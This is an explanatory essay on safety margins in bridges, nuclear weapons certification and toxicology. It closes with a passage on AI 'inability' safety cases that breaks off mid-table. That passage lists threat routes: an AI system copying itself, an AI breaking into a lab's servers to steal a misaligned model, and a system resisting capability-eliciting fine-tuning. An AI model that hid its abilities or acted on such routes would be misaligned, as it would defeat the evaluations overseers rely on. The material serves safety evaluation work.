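A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can also reduce the doubt. If two independent methods each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 0.25 percent of the time, and the risk from model doubt falls from 3 percent to 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for having this structure. Its first argument was that any black holes would decay. The second was that black holes that didn't decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and the third was that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two strength calculations that rely on the same faulty measurement of the corroded steel wouldn't reduce the risk in this way.

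### Why the lower tail of T matters most

If Q is exactly 60 tons, the risk is the chance that T is below 60. If Q is uncertain, the engineers work out this chance for every possible load and average the results, weighted by how likely each load is. Neither calculation uses the best estimate of T directly. The estimate matters only because changing it usually shifts the lower tail of T's distribution too.

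With model doubt in the calculation, that link no longer holds. Suppose new research raises the best estimate of T from 100 to 200 tons but leaves the 5 percent doubt unchanged. The 0.00017 falls almost to zero, but the total risk is still 3 percent. Evidence that rules out values below 60 would be far more useful, even if it left the best estimate at 100.

The shape of the tail affects the calculated risk even without model doubt. Engineers often describe the strength of a material with a log-normal curve, which is skewed and has a thinner lower tail than a bell curve. With the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 10, the log-normal curve gives a risk of about 0.00003, less than a fifth of the bell curve's 0.00017. Results from fifty test specimens could easily fit both curves. An engineer would have to break about 10,000 specimens, on average, to see one from the weakest ten-thousandth,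 so the shape of the far tail is mostly an assumption. JCSS advises engineers who can't choose between two well-fitting distributions to take the one that gives the lower reliability. For strength, that is the one with the heavier lower tail, which here is the bell curve.

### What past survival shows

Surviving the present level can make the next increase riskier, although people often cite that survival to defend the increase. Suppose we know only that T lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The level has risen to 60 without harm, and somebody proposes 65. T must lie in the remaining 40 units, and the step covers 5 of them, so the risk is 5/40 = 12.5 percent. Dividing by the original 100 units would give only 5 percent, because it would ignore that T is now known to be above 60. If the system survives each further step, the step from 90 to 95 will carry a risk of 50 percent.

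Survival has lowered the chance that T is below 65 from 65 percent, before anyone had tried any level, to 12.5 percent. But it doesn't justify believing that each successful step makes the next one safer. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) builds this kind of learning into a model of climate policy. The policymaker in the model learns that temperatures the world has already reached are free of tipping points, so a threshold, if there is one, becomes more likely to lie in the temperatures still ahead.

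The qualification "if there is one" can change the answer substantially. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists at any level up to 100, and otherwise T is uniform as before. Survival at 60 raises the chance that there is no threshold to 71 percent, and the step to 65 then carries a risk of about 3.6 percent. Someone who says that past success makes the next step safe may be relying on a belief that the threshold doesn't exist, and should argue for that belief directly.

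A load test can reduce doubt about a model more than a good deal of further calculation can. The bridge leg's survival, for example, is mainly evidence about the engineers' method. If the method is right, the leg was almost certain to hold exactly 60 tons, so the engineers learn little from its survival. If the method is wrong, the leg had a 60 percent chance of breaking. Survival therefore lowers the chance that the method is wrong from 5 percent to about 2 percent, and the risk of going on to 65 tons is about 0.3 percent.

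But the engineers have to know that the load reached 60 tons and that the leg hasn't weakened since. The Fern Hollow Bridge had served successfully for decades, but with stronger legs than it had in 2022.

The inference also assumes that someone would have noticed if the level had crossed T. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies cases where the harm comes later, as it might if the Greenland ice sheet has already passed the point at which its melting speeds up. In such cases, T may be below the current level even though no harm has appeared. Suppose again that T is uniform from 0 to 100 and the level jumps from 0 to 60. If the level has crossed T, the harm has a 50 percent chance of appearing each year. The probability that the level has crossed T and the first year is quiet is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability that it hasn't crossed T is 0.4. After one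 quiet year, the chance that it has crossed T is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43 percent. After five quiet years at the same level, the chance is about 4.5 percent.

Liski and Salanié call this remaining probability the legacy of the past. It is higher after a fast, recent rise than after the same rise long ago, so two systems at the same level can face very different risks even if neither has had a catastrophe so far. The right response depends on whether a lower level would reduce the eventual damage. In a pandemic, for example, rising infections might set off a collapse of the health system. If cutting infections would make the collapse less damaging, a planner with a large legacy may do best to impose a strict lockdown, wait while the legacy shrinks, and then let infections rise again, possibly past the earlier level. If cutting infections would barely reduce the damage, a larger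 legacy makes the best policy less cautious, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits of activity before the collapse.

One safety argument for colliders was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ord and colleagues describe a gap in this argument that Tegmark and Bostrom found in 2005. Even if such disasters were common, they would leave no survivors, so every observer would live on a planet that had happened to escape and would see much the same evidence as if they were rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By then, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years, its safety justified by the uncorrected argument.

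### Calculated probabilities or fixed safety factors

Most engineers have relied on safety factors instead of calculating β. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* dates the earliest explicit factors in engineering to the 1860s. According to the civil engineer Galambos, safety factors evolved from past successes and failures and from research on how structures behave. Past successes provide limited evidence, though. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that because most structures never collapse, engineers generally don't know how much strength those structures have in reserve. A factor that has worked for a century might be barely sufficient or four times larger than necessary.

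Some engineers have wanted to replace safety factors with probabilities. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* calls the probability of failure the only rational quantitative measure of safety, and says that a single value of the safety factor has no engineering significance except as the middle of a distribution. The bridge leg example supports this view. The ratio of estimated strength to estimated load is 100/60, or 1.67, whether the standard deviation of T is 10 or 20, yet the risk is 150 times as high in the second case. To hold the risk to one in a thousand, the engineers need a ratio of about 1.5 in the first case and 2.75 in the second. A factor of 2 would therefore waste steel in the first case and leave the leg too weak in the second.

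Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They consider probabilities especially useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. In the example, the formula showed that testing the steel was worth more than weighing the traffic, which no fixed factor could have shown. But they argue that most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure, and that some dangers can't be given a meaningful probability at all. They regard safety factors as indispensable for those dangers.

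Hansson's encyclopedia entry lists what the factors are meant to cover:

- loads higher than the designers foresaw
- material worse than they foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- failure mechanisms that nobody may know about
- human error in the design or the calculations

The formula for β accounts for unexpected loads and poor material, because engineers can measure how much loads and materials vary. They can sometimes also account for errors in a theory by comparing its predictions with experiments, as criticality analysts do when they estimate a bias. The calculation usually omits unknown mechanisms and human error. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, could hardly have assigned a probability to reactions that they had left out of their model. If engineers calculate a safety factor from a target β, the factor has the same omissions.

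A safety factor gives some protection against errors that nobody has identified. With the 5 percent model doubt from the example, the risk from such errors is 0.05 divided by the ratio of 100 tons to the load. This risk is 3 percent at a ratio of 1.67 and about 0.6 percent at 8, the factor for lift ropes. Reducing it to 0.1 percent takes a ratio of 50. Anyone who calls a particular factor *large enough* is therefore making an implicit claim about probability. For lifts and bridges, long experience with similar structures can support that claim. There is no such experience for a new kind of system, so there is little evidence that a factor borrowed from another field is large enough.

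Supporters of probabilistic design reply that their methods can in principle handle ignorance too. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, thinks that a Bayesian approach, which expresses lack of knowledge as probabilities, should be able to deal with all the uncertainties involved. He acknowledges that engineers still use other concepts in practice, such as robustness, which means designing a structure so that the loss of one part doesn't bring down the rest. The methods also leave room for choice. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* warns that the cost of failure to be entered in a code can differ by several orders of magnitude between two probabilistic formats that are about equally justifiable. It calls for a standard code so that engineers at least make the same choices, which would make their results comparable but not necessarily correct.

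Clausen and Cantwell defend safety factors more modestly in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*. They see such rules as ways to decide from incomplete data, which people use because the rules are simple and because they can't or won't put off the judgement. On this view, an engineer who applies a factor of 8 has followed a reasonable procedure, but that alone doesn't make the lift safe, and the same could be said of an engineer who reports a β of 3.58.

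When new European codes were putting more weight on separate factors for loads and materials, Thorburn and MacArthur thought that this emphasis disguised the real risk of failure. They believed the greatest danger to the public came from gross errors in design or construction. Fern Hollow fits their view, since the engineers would have needed an extra safety factor of nearly 9 to make up for their mistakes in the load rating. A second engineer could have found those mistakes by measuring the asphalt and repeating the buckling calculation.

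## Setting margins for nuclear weapons and toxic chemicals

An engineer who doubts a bridge's rating can measure the asphalt or load a sample of the steel until it breaks. Nuclear weapons designers and toxicologists have to estimate the danger threshold less directly. US designers haven't set off a warhead since 1992, so they rely on old tests and computer models. Toxicologists can't deliberately give people harmful doses, so they rely mostly on animal experiments. The designers estimate the errors for each weapon and compare them with the margin, while toxicologists usually take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people.

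### Performance gates

In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos, the two US laboratories that design nuclear explosives, began developing a way to judge, without tests, whether ageing warheads would still work. They called it *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, or QMU. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, presented it as a common framework for both.

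Most modern warheads have two nuclear stages, and the first, the primary, has to release enough energy to drive the second. Unlike a bridge, which fails when the load is too high, a warhead fails when this energy is too low, so the margin is the amount by which the energy exceeds the threshold.

In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the method for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They explain it with a petrol engine, in which a spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel. Above the minimum, a stronger spark makes almost no difference to the energy released, and below it the fuel doesn't burn. They call the steep drop near the minimum a cliff, and the whole pass-or-fail process a gate. In QMU, a *performance gate* is the range of values that a quantity has to reach for the weapon to work. Designers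 define gates for successive stages of the explosion.

Let Q again be the estimated quantity and T the estimated threshold, so that the margin is M = Q − T. The true quantity might be lower than Q by as much as *b*, and the true threshold might be higher than T by as much as *a*. In the simplest version, which the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* describes, the total uncertainty is

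U = a + b.

If M is greater than U, the lowest credible quantity still exceeds the highest credible threshold. Designers express this as a ratio, M/U, which must be above 1. This is the bridge condition, T − Q > a + b, with T and Q exchanged.

### Four ratios for one weapon

Suppose Q is 100 units and T is 60, which gives a margin M of 40. The designers state each error as two standard deviations, 10 for the quantity and 20 for the threshold. If they add the errors, U is 30 and M/U is 40/30 = 1.33. If they use the root sum of squares, U is √(10² + 20²) = 22.4 and M/U is 1.79.

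Eardley and colleagues say that it is customary to combine independent errors by taking the root sum of squares, and that adding them is more conservative. Whether a weapon passes can depend on which method the designers use. With a margin of 25 instead of 40, the ratio is 0.83 if they add the errors and 1.12 if they take the root sum of squares.

The ratio also depends on how many standard deviations the designers count. When the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* compared the laboratories, Los Alamos was using two and Livermore one. For the same imaginary weapon, that difference and the choice of rule give four ratios:

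| Errors stated as | Errors added | Root sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| One standard deviation | 2.67 | 3.58 |

The 3.58 is the reliability index β of the bridge leg, which had the same margin and the same standard deviations. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting U, so their ratio is always lower by 1, and a weapon passes if the ratio is above zero. The two laboratories also defined T differently. Los Alamos tied the minimum primary yield to 80 percent of the weapon's total yield, and Livermore tied it to 90 percent. A reader can't tell whether a warhead's ratio of 1.5 is good without knowing all of these choices.

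The required ratio depends on the tails of the error distribution. If U is an absolute bound, a ratio just above 1 is enough. If U is one standard deviation of a bell curve, Eardley and colleagues calculate that their ratio must exceed 2 for more than 99.8 percent assurance, which corresponds to a ratio of 3 in the table. The ratio must be much larger if the distribution has long tails, which they describe as the chance that something is "broken".

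### What the reviewers found

Eardley and colleagues judged QMU highly promising but unfinished. The laboratories told them about many possible failure modes, and for most of these M/U was between 2 and 10. The designers changed one component whose ratio was unsatisfactory. The change will greatly increase that ratio and slightly reduce another component's.

But a design change can also increase the uncertainty, because the new design differs from the one that earlier designers tested. It can bring the weapon closer to another threshold, too. The National Research Council warned that extra yield margin might raise concerns about *one-point safety*, the requirement that an accidental detonation at one point of the conventional explosive must not set off a significant nuclear explosion. Designers want the primary to stay well above one threshold in use and well below another in an accident,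 and a more energetic primary may help only with the first.

Weapons designers have a long record of predictions followed by full tests, which few other users of margin arguments have. Eardley and colleagues estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests surprised the experts, either because the yield wasn't what they expected or because there was a yield when they expected none. That is 2 percent, more than a hundred times the 0.00017 that a β of 3.58 implies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the designers, because they carried out some of those tests to explore what they didn't understand, and they tested the weapons now in the stockpile more carefully than earlier ones. The 24 is also a guess based on informal conversations. Eardley and colleagues suggested that a historian who had never designed weapons should go through the records and count the surprises.

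*Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the founding paper on quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly" without defining the word. Livermore calculated a single ratio of margin to uncertainty for a key failure mode of one warhead, but conceded that the scientific support for its way of combining errors was limited. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for a gate, partly because the Defense Department might think the method was more formal than it was. GAO also criticised the programme's management. The agency in charge had said that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials couldn't show how they had measured this.

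An earlier advisory council had seen no evidence that anyone could, even in principle, turn the margins at all the gates into a probability that the whole weapon would work. The laboratories replied that they weren't trying to do that. They only checked that the margin at each gate exceeded the uncertainty.

In 2009 the National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* called the QMU framework "sound and valuable" but found the list of gates incomplete. The Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reported that in their 2007 assessment the laboratories had explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed to be the most important. The W88 warhead had a small primary margin from the start because its designers wanted a high yield for its weight, and QMU analysis led Los Alamos to make two design changes that should increase that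 margin.

The council was more worried about U than about M. The simulations leave out some physical processes and treat others crudely. They also contain four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", which designers set to make the results match old tests. The council called these knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. Designers can measure a simulation's error only by comparing it with experiments, and they have no clear way to tell whether the error on the next problem will be similar. Criticality analysts face the same difficulty, but they can often find new experiments that resemble their case. The council thought that a new warhead could in principle be certified without a nuclear test if its design was "close" to tested ones, and asked the laboratories to study how to measure closeness.

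A ratio also doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from natural variation or lack of knowledge. Suppose that one device in ten is a dud. With two devices, the chance that at least one works is 99 percent. If instead there is a 10 percent chance that the whole design is faulty, a second device doesn't improve the odds. For this reason, Pilch, Trucano and Helton object to treating QMU as a set of ratios in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2006). They want decision makers to see how analysts arrived at each U.

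### The case for a probabilistic version

Wallstrom (2011), in *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, argues that passing every gate is a poor guide to whether a weapon is reliable. In one of his examples, a weapon passes all four gates but has a reliability of only 0.83. That figure follows if the error at each gate is normally distributed and the margin on either side is just over two standard deviations. Each gate then has about a 95.4 percent chance of success, and the chance of success at all four is 0.954⁴, or about 0.83.

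A designer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a reliable design. Suppose a quantity has four independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the designer allows two standard deviations for each error and adds them, U is 8 and a margin of 7.9 fails. But the combined standard deviation is only √4 = 2, so the margin is nearly four standard deviations and the reliability is about 0.9999. Wallstrom gives a similar example with the same reliability.

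Wallstrom's remedy is to assign a probability distribution to each quantity and calculate the reliability of the whole weapon. His method agrees with ordinary QMU when every error has a strict bound, and a weapon that passes then has a reliability of 1, but the two methods differ when the errors have tails. Defenders of ordinary QMU can say that they don't have to invent distributions with little evidence. Wallstrom answers that they do so anyway, because cutting off a distribution at U sets the probability of anything beyond it to zero, which is the most optimistic assumption possible about a tail.

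He is right about that, but the National Research Council had already described problems with using distributions directly. In the calculations it was shown, analysts had treated every value in an input's range as equally likely, so the shape of the resulting distribution reflected that assumption more than any evidence. Varying more inputs would almost certainly have widened the distribution. The council also thought that some gaps in knowledge allow only bounds, not probabilities. Wallstrom recommends trying many distributions, which avoids false precision but may leave the designer with a wide range of reliabilities. A designer who sees a range of 0.83 to 0.9999 at least knows that the evidence doesn't settle the reliability.

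### From an animal study to a human limit

Toxicologists have the more familiar problem of keeping a dose *below* a threshold. Suppose a company feeds a pesticide to groups of rats for two years, at daily doses of 0, 10, 30 and 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rats on 30 milligrams have clearly fewer red blood cells than the untreated ones, while the rats on 10 show no harmful change. The highest dose without a detectable harmful effect, here 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, is called the *no-observed-adverse-effect level*, or NOAEL.

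The toxicologist divides the NOAEL by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Toxicologists call these safety factors *uncertainty factors*. The result is an *acceptable daily intake* of

10 / (10 × 10) = 0.1 milligrams per kilogram,

or 6 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

The NOAEL is a rough estimate of the threshold. It has to be one of the doses the company chose to test, so the rats' true threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 30, or below 10 if the study missed a small effect, as small studies easily do. If none of 10 rats develops a tumour, the true tumour rate at that dose could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 50 rats, it could be as high as about 6 percent. Criticality analysts get their 59 samples from the same calculation. A company that uses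 fewer animals is therefore more likely to get a high NOAEL, and so a higher limit, from weaker evidence.

The *benchmark dose*, which the statistician Kenny Crump proposed in 1984, removes this reward. The toxicologist fits a curve to the results for all the doses and finds the dose that causes a small effect chosen in advance, such as a 5 percent fall in red blood cells or tumours in an additional 10 percent of animals. The toxicologist then calculates the limit from the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. Suppose the benchmark dose in the rat study is 18 and its lower bound is 12. Dividing 12 by 100 gives a limit of 0.12, or 7.2 milligrams a day for the same person. With fewer rats, the interval would be wider and the limit lower.

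Somebody still has to decide that a 5 percent fall is small enough. Using the NOAEL involves a similar but hidden decision, because anyone who relies on a study that can't detect a 5 percent fall is in effect treating that fall as harmless.

### The evidence for the two tens

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. They didn't calculate it, and they regarded it as a good target rather than an exact measure of safety. Later researchers have looked for evidence that would support or correct it.

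Part of the factor for species has a physiological explanation. Small animals generally clear chemicals faster for their weight than large ones. If clearance rises with body weight to the power of 0.75, a common approximation, a 250-gram rat needs a dose per kilogram about (70/0.25)^0.25 = 4.1 times as high as a 70-kilogram person to reach the same average concentration in the blood. The ratio is about 7 for a 30-gram mouse and 1.6 for a 10-kilogram dog. A factor of 10 therefore gives much more protection when the evidence comes from dogs than when it comes from mice, because it leaves a factor of about 6 for other differences between dogs and people, compared with about 2.5 for rats and 1.4 for mice.

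Since the 1990s toxicologists have often split the safety factor for differences between species into 4 for how the body handles a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react to it. They split the factor for differences among people into two equal parts of about 3.2. If they have measurements for a particular chemical, they can use those in place of one of these parts and keep the others.

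Studies of medicines suggest that a factor of 3.2 covers the differences in blood concentration among most healthy adults. That factor can be far too small for newborns, whose enzymes are immature, and for people with a genetic variant that disables the main enzyme for breaking down a drug. In 1996 the US Congress required an extra factor of 10 for pesticides in food to protect children, unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe.

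The tenfold safety factor for differences between species can be far too small. Rats and mice largely tolerate thalidomide at doses far above those that caused severe birth defects in people, so a toxicologist with only a rat study would have overestimated the human threshold by much more than a factor of 10.

A factor of 100 is probably larger than necessary for a typical chemical. A person needs the full factor only if the average human is ten times as sensitive to the chemical as the rats were, and that person is ten times as sensitive as the average human. Few cases will combine the two. But the extra margin may be the only protection against effects the study didn't look for, and toxicologists don't know in advance which chemical will be the next thalidomide.

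### Replacing the tens with distributions

In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a probabilistic method that replaces each safety factor of ten with a distribution. Users first decide how large an effect they want to prevent, in what share of the population, and with what confidence. The share accounts for natural variation among people and the confidence accounts for lack of knowledge, much like the two figures in a 95/95 tolerance limit.

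For the pesticide, suppose that the aim is 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of people would lose 5 percent of their red blood cells. The spreads in this example are close to the method's defaults:

| Step | Best estimate | Could be worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark dose in rats | 18 mg/kg | 1.5 |
| Body size, rat to human | divide by 5 | treated as exact |
| Other differences between species | divide by 1 | 3 |
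| Typical person to the most sensitive 1 percent | divide by 9.7 | 4.3 |

Each error has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding its factor in the last column. The best estimate of the dose is 18 / (5 × 9.7) = 0.37 milligrams per kilogram. Taking the worse value at every step would divide this by 1.5 × 3 × 4.3, or about 19, and give 0.019. But if the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be that large at once. The method assumes that each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the analyst combines the logarithms of the three factors by root sum of squares, as a weapons designer might combine two errors. This gives a combined factor of about 6.5 and a limit of 0.057 milligrams per kilogram.

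The conventional limit of 0.12 is about twice as high and, on the same assumptions, gives 84 percent confidence instead of 95. It may still be reasonable, but a regulator who knows only that somebody divided by 100 can't tell how much protection it provides.

The calculation also shows that research on differences among people would help, since they contribute about 60 percent of the variance. The rat study contributes only about 5 percent, so repeating it with more rats would hardly change the limit.

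The default distributions come from chemicals that toxicologists have already studied, and a new one may not resemble them. The method is also politically difficult because regulators have to state how many people may go unprotected. If 60 million people eat the pesticide, 1 percent of them is 600,000. The factor of 100 didn't guarantee protection for everybody either, but regulators could use it without stating that number.

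### Carcinogens that may have no threshold

Some chemicals cause cancer by damaging DNA. In principle even a tiny dose could start a tumour, so toxicologists can't assume there is a threshold. Since 2005 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed such chemicals in food with the *margin of exposure*. This is the lower bound of the benchmark dose (usually the dose that causes tumours in an additional 10 percent of animals) divided by the dose that people get. EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern for public health.

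EFSA's margin of 10,000 starts with the usual factor of 100. EFSA multiplies this by 10 because people differ in how well they repair DNA and control the growth of damaged cells. It multiplies by 10 again because the benchmark dose causes tumours and nobody knows how quickly the risk falls at lower doses. If the risk fell in a straight line from 10 percent at the benchmark dose, a ten-thousandth of that dose would carry a lifetime risk of one in 100,000. EFSA doesn't claim that its margin corresponds to this risk, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally does assume a straight line for such carcinogens.

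Acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food, has a much smaller margin. In 2015 EFSA put the lower bound of its benchmark dose at 0.17 milligrams per kilogram a day. Average adults consumed about 0.0004 milligrams per kilogram a day, a margin of 425, and toddlers with a high intake consumed 0.0034, a margin of 50. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, a lifelong margin of 50 would mean a risk of 0.2 percent, although studies of people hadn't shown that acrylamide in food causes cancer. EFSA concluded that the margins indicated a concern. The European Union responded by requiring food businesses to reduce acrylamide, but it didn't ban the foods that contain it. In practice, a margin below 10,000 prompts regulators to act, though they don't claim that harm begins there.

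### Poor data and margins that prove too small

Toxicologists usually respond to poor data by adding factors of up to 10 each. They may add one if every tested dose caused harm, if the study was short, or if nobody has tested for an important effect such as birth defects. Suppose the lowest dose in a short rat study was 30 and it harmed the animals. Two extra factors of 10 raise the usual 100 to 10,000, which puts the limit at 0.003. A 2002 EPA review recommended that the total shouldn't exceed 3,000, so the agency would set no limit in this case until it had better data. The ceiling is sensible because a limit with a factor of 10,000 looks as exact as any other but mainly reflects the toxicologist's lack of knowledge.

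When nobody has tested a chemical, toxicologists can sometimes estimate its threshold from tests of similar chemicals. In 1996, Ian Munro and colleagues collected results for 613 chemicals and sorted them into three classes by structure. In the class likely to be most toxic, 5 percent of the no-effect levels were below about 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by a safety margin of 100 gives 0.0015 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.09 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person. The method depends on the untested chemical being like the tested ones in its class. Regulators exclude some groups, such as certain very potent carcinogens, because they know the method would fail for them.

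Weapons laboratories have no standard multiplier to allow for what they don't know. They can increase the uncertainty (U), redesign the part to increase the margin (M), or rely on the judgement of experienced designers. At Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the nonnuclear parts of US warheads, analysts often measure the margin from a written requirement instead of the point of failure. *An Overview of QMU at Sandia* (Miller, 2015) gives an example in which the requirement is 9. The best estimate of the value that nearly all the components achieve is 9.35, with a lower confidence bound of 8.97. The margin is therefore 0.35 and the uncertainty is 0.38. The component falls short because the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 0.92, which is less than 1.

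A component that falls short of its requirement may still work in use, because whoever wrote the requirement may have set it well above what the weapon needs. Miller notes that the full margin to failure is often unknown and lists tests to failure among Sandia's plans. In *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007) call the hidden part of the margin "stealth" margin. It protects against a weak component, but because it is hidden, managers can't tell a harmless shortfall from a serious one.

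Sandia can test many of its parts, and Diegert and colleagues report that stockpile tests almost never revealed a margin that was too small. When a part failed, the cause was usually a mistake in production or assembly. The laboratories can't test the nuclear stages in this way. If a margin there is too small, designers have to discover it through ageing studies, smaller experiments or a better calculation, as Los Alamos did with the W88. If all of these share a mistake, the problem could go unnoticed until a weapon fails in use.

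Toxicologists may learn from a more sensitive study that a limit was too high. In 2006 EFSA set a limit for bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, by dividing a no-effect level of 5 milligrams per kilogram by 100. In 2023, mainly because of changes seen in the immune cells of mice, it lowered the limit from the 4 micrograms per kilogram then in force to 0.2 nanograms, 250,000 times lower than the 2006 limit. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disputed the reasoning and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, but still 250 times lower than the 2006 limit. No plausible safety factor would have covered the difference, because the earlier limit was based on a different kind of harm.

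Sometimes the evidence comes from people who have already been harmed. In 2010 a joint expert committee of the WHO and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization withdrew its limit for lead, 25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a week, after estimating that children with that intake would lose at least 3 IQ points. A doctor could not have noticed such a loss in a single child, but researchers found it by comparing the test scores and blood lead of more than a thousand children in several countries.

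## Arguing that an AI system is not capable enough to cause catastrophe

AI developers have to judge a system before it causes a catastrophe, whereas regulators could withdraw the limit for lead after children had been harmed. Developers have mostly relied on an *inability argument*, the claim that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. When this is written as a margin argument, Q is the system's capability and T is the capability at which catastrophe becomes possible.

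Clymer and colleagues compare an inability argument to explaining that a diamond is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant. The explanation doesn't depend on locks or on the robber's honesty. An inability argument assumes that people can use the system without restrictions, as if the developer had published it for anyone to download and modify, so an argument that relies on filters or monitoring is not an inability argument.

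### The six subclaims

"Catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer starts by naming the outcomes to rule out. A *red team*, a group of testers who think like attackers, then lists the routes to each outcome. For each route it designs a *proxy task*, a safe test chosen so that failing it is evidence of being unable to do the dangerous thing. Clymer and colleagues give three examples:

| Outcome | Route | Proxy task |
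|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development correctly |
| An AI system gains destructive power on its own | It earns money online and copies itself | Open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks |
| An AI system steals a more powerful, misaligned one | It breaks into the laboratory's servers | Find weaknesses in a login system, given the relevant information |

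The argument then depends on six subclaims:

1. The red team has identified routes by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the outcomes.
2. A system that fails the proxy tasks can't complete those routes.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use.
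6. The red team is nearly as good at finding routes as attackers and the AI system would be.

Fine-tuning appears twice because a failed test proves much less than a passed one. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a system that completes a task certainly has the ability, so success sets a lower bound on its capability. A margin argument needs an upper bound, because its premise is that the quantity is at most Q. The third and fourth subclaims are supposed to supply it. Members of the red team do the proxy task themselves, record how they did it, and train the system on the recordings. If the system still fails, it probably lacks the ability.

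Clymer and colleagues list four ways this fine-tuning could miss an ability, so a system that still fails the task afterward only probably lacks the ability. The system might be able to do the task by a method that the recordings don't show. The training process might fail for technical reasons. The recordings might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training. They conclude that researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals what a system can do.

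The fifth subclaim is the premise about actual use and time. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that can't help make a biological weapon when it is released but learns the missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A more ordinary risk comes from *scaffolding*, the software and prompting methods that people build around a model. For example, getting models to reason step by step greatly improved their performance. A developer can watch for such advances and withdraw the system if necessary, or show that the safety margin is large enough to cover them.

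The last subclaim is a comparison because every red team will miss some routes, as Clymer and colleagues concede. The developer therefore has to say who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think that a developer may be able to justify this for human misuse, though with difficulty if the attackers work for a well-resourced state. They consider it much harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might notice routes that no human would.

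### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks and sets it out as claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Arguments break this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, for example that the system scored below a certain level on a certain test. The template also includes *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

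In the template, each route consists of a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply. This person might be a data analyst with little knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The AI system must not make the non-expert as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. In the template, *uplift* means a rise from one tier to the next.

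Developers can't test every combination of actor, method and target. Goemans and colleagues ask them to test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The proxy tasks are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. They can be marked automatically because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To interpret the scores, the developer also gives the challenges to people at each skill level. One of the template's defeaters is that developers have a commercial incentive to choose challenges on which their system does badly.

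All of this covers only known types of attack, because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack they haven't thought of. For novel attacks, the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and take the system offline if necessary. Safety then depends on how fast the developer reacts rather than on the limits of the system's capabilities. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might come faster than the response, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

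### A worked example with invented results

Suppose a company wants to offer an AI system over the internet for a year. It is worried about a technical non-expert attacking a water utility, so it assembles 200 challenges on finding vulnerabilities and 200 on exploiting them. The average scores are:

| Who attempts the challenges | Finding | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with a search engine | 12% | 8% |
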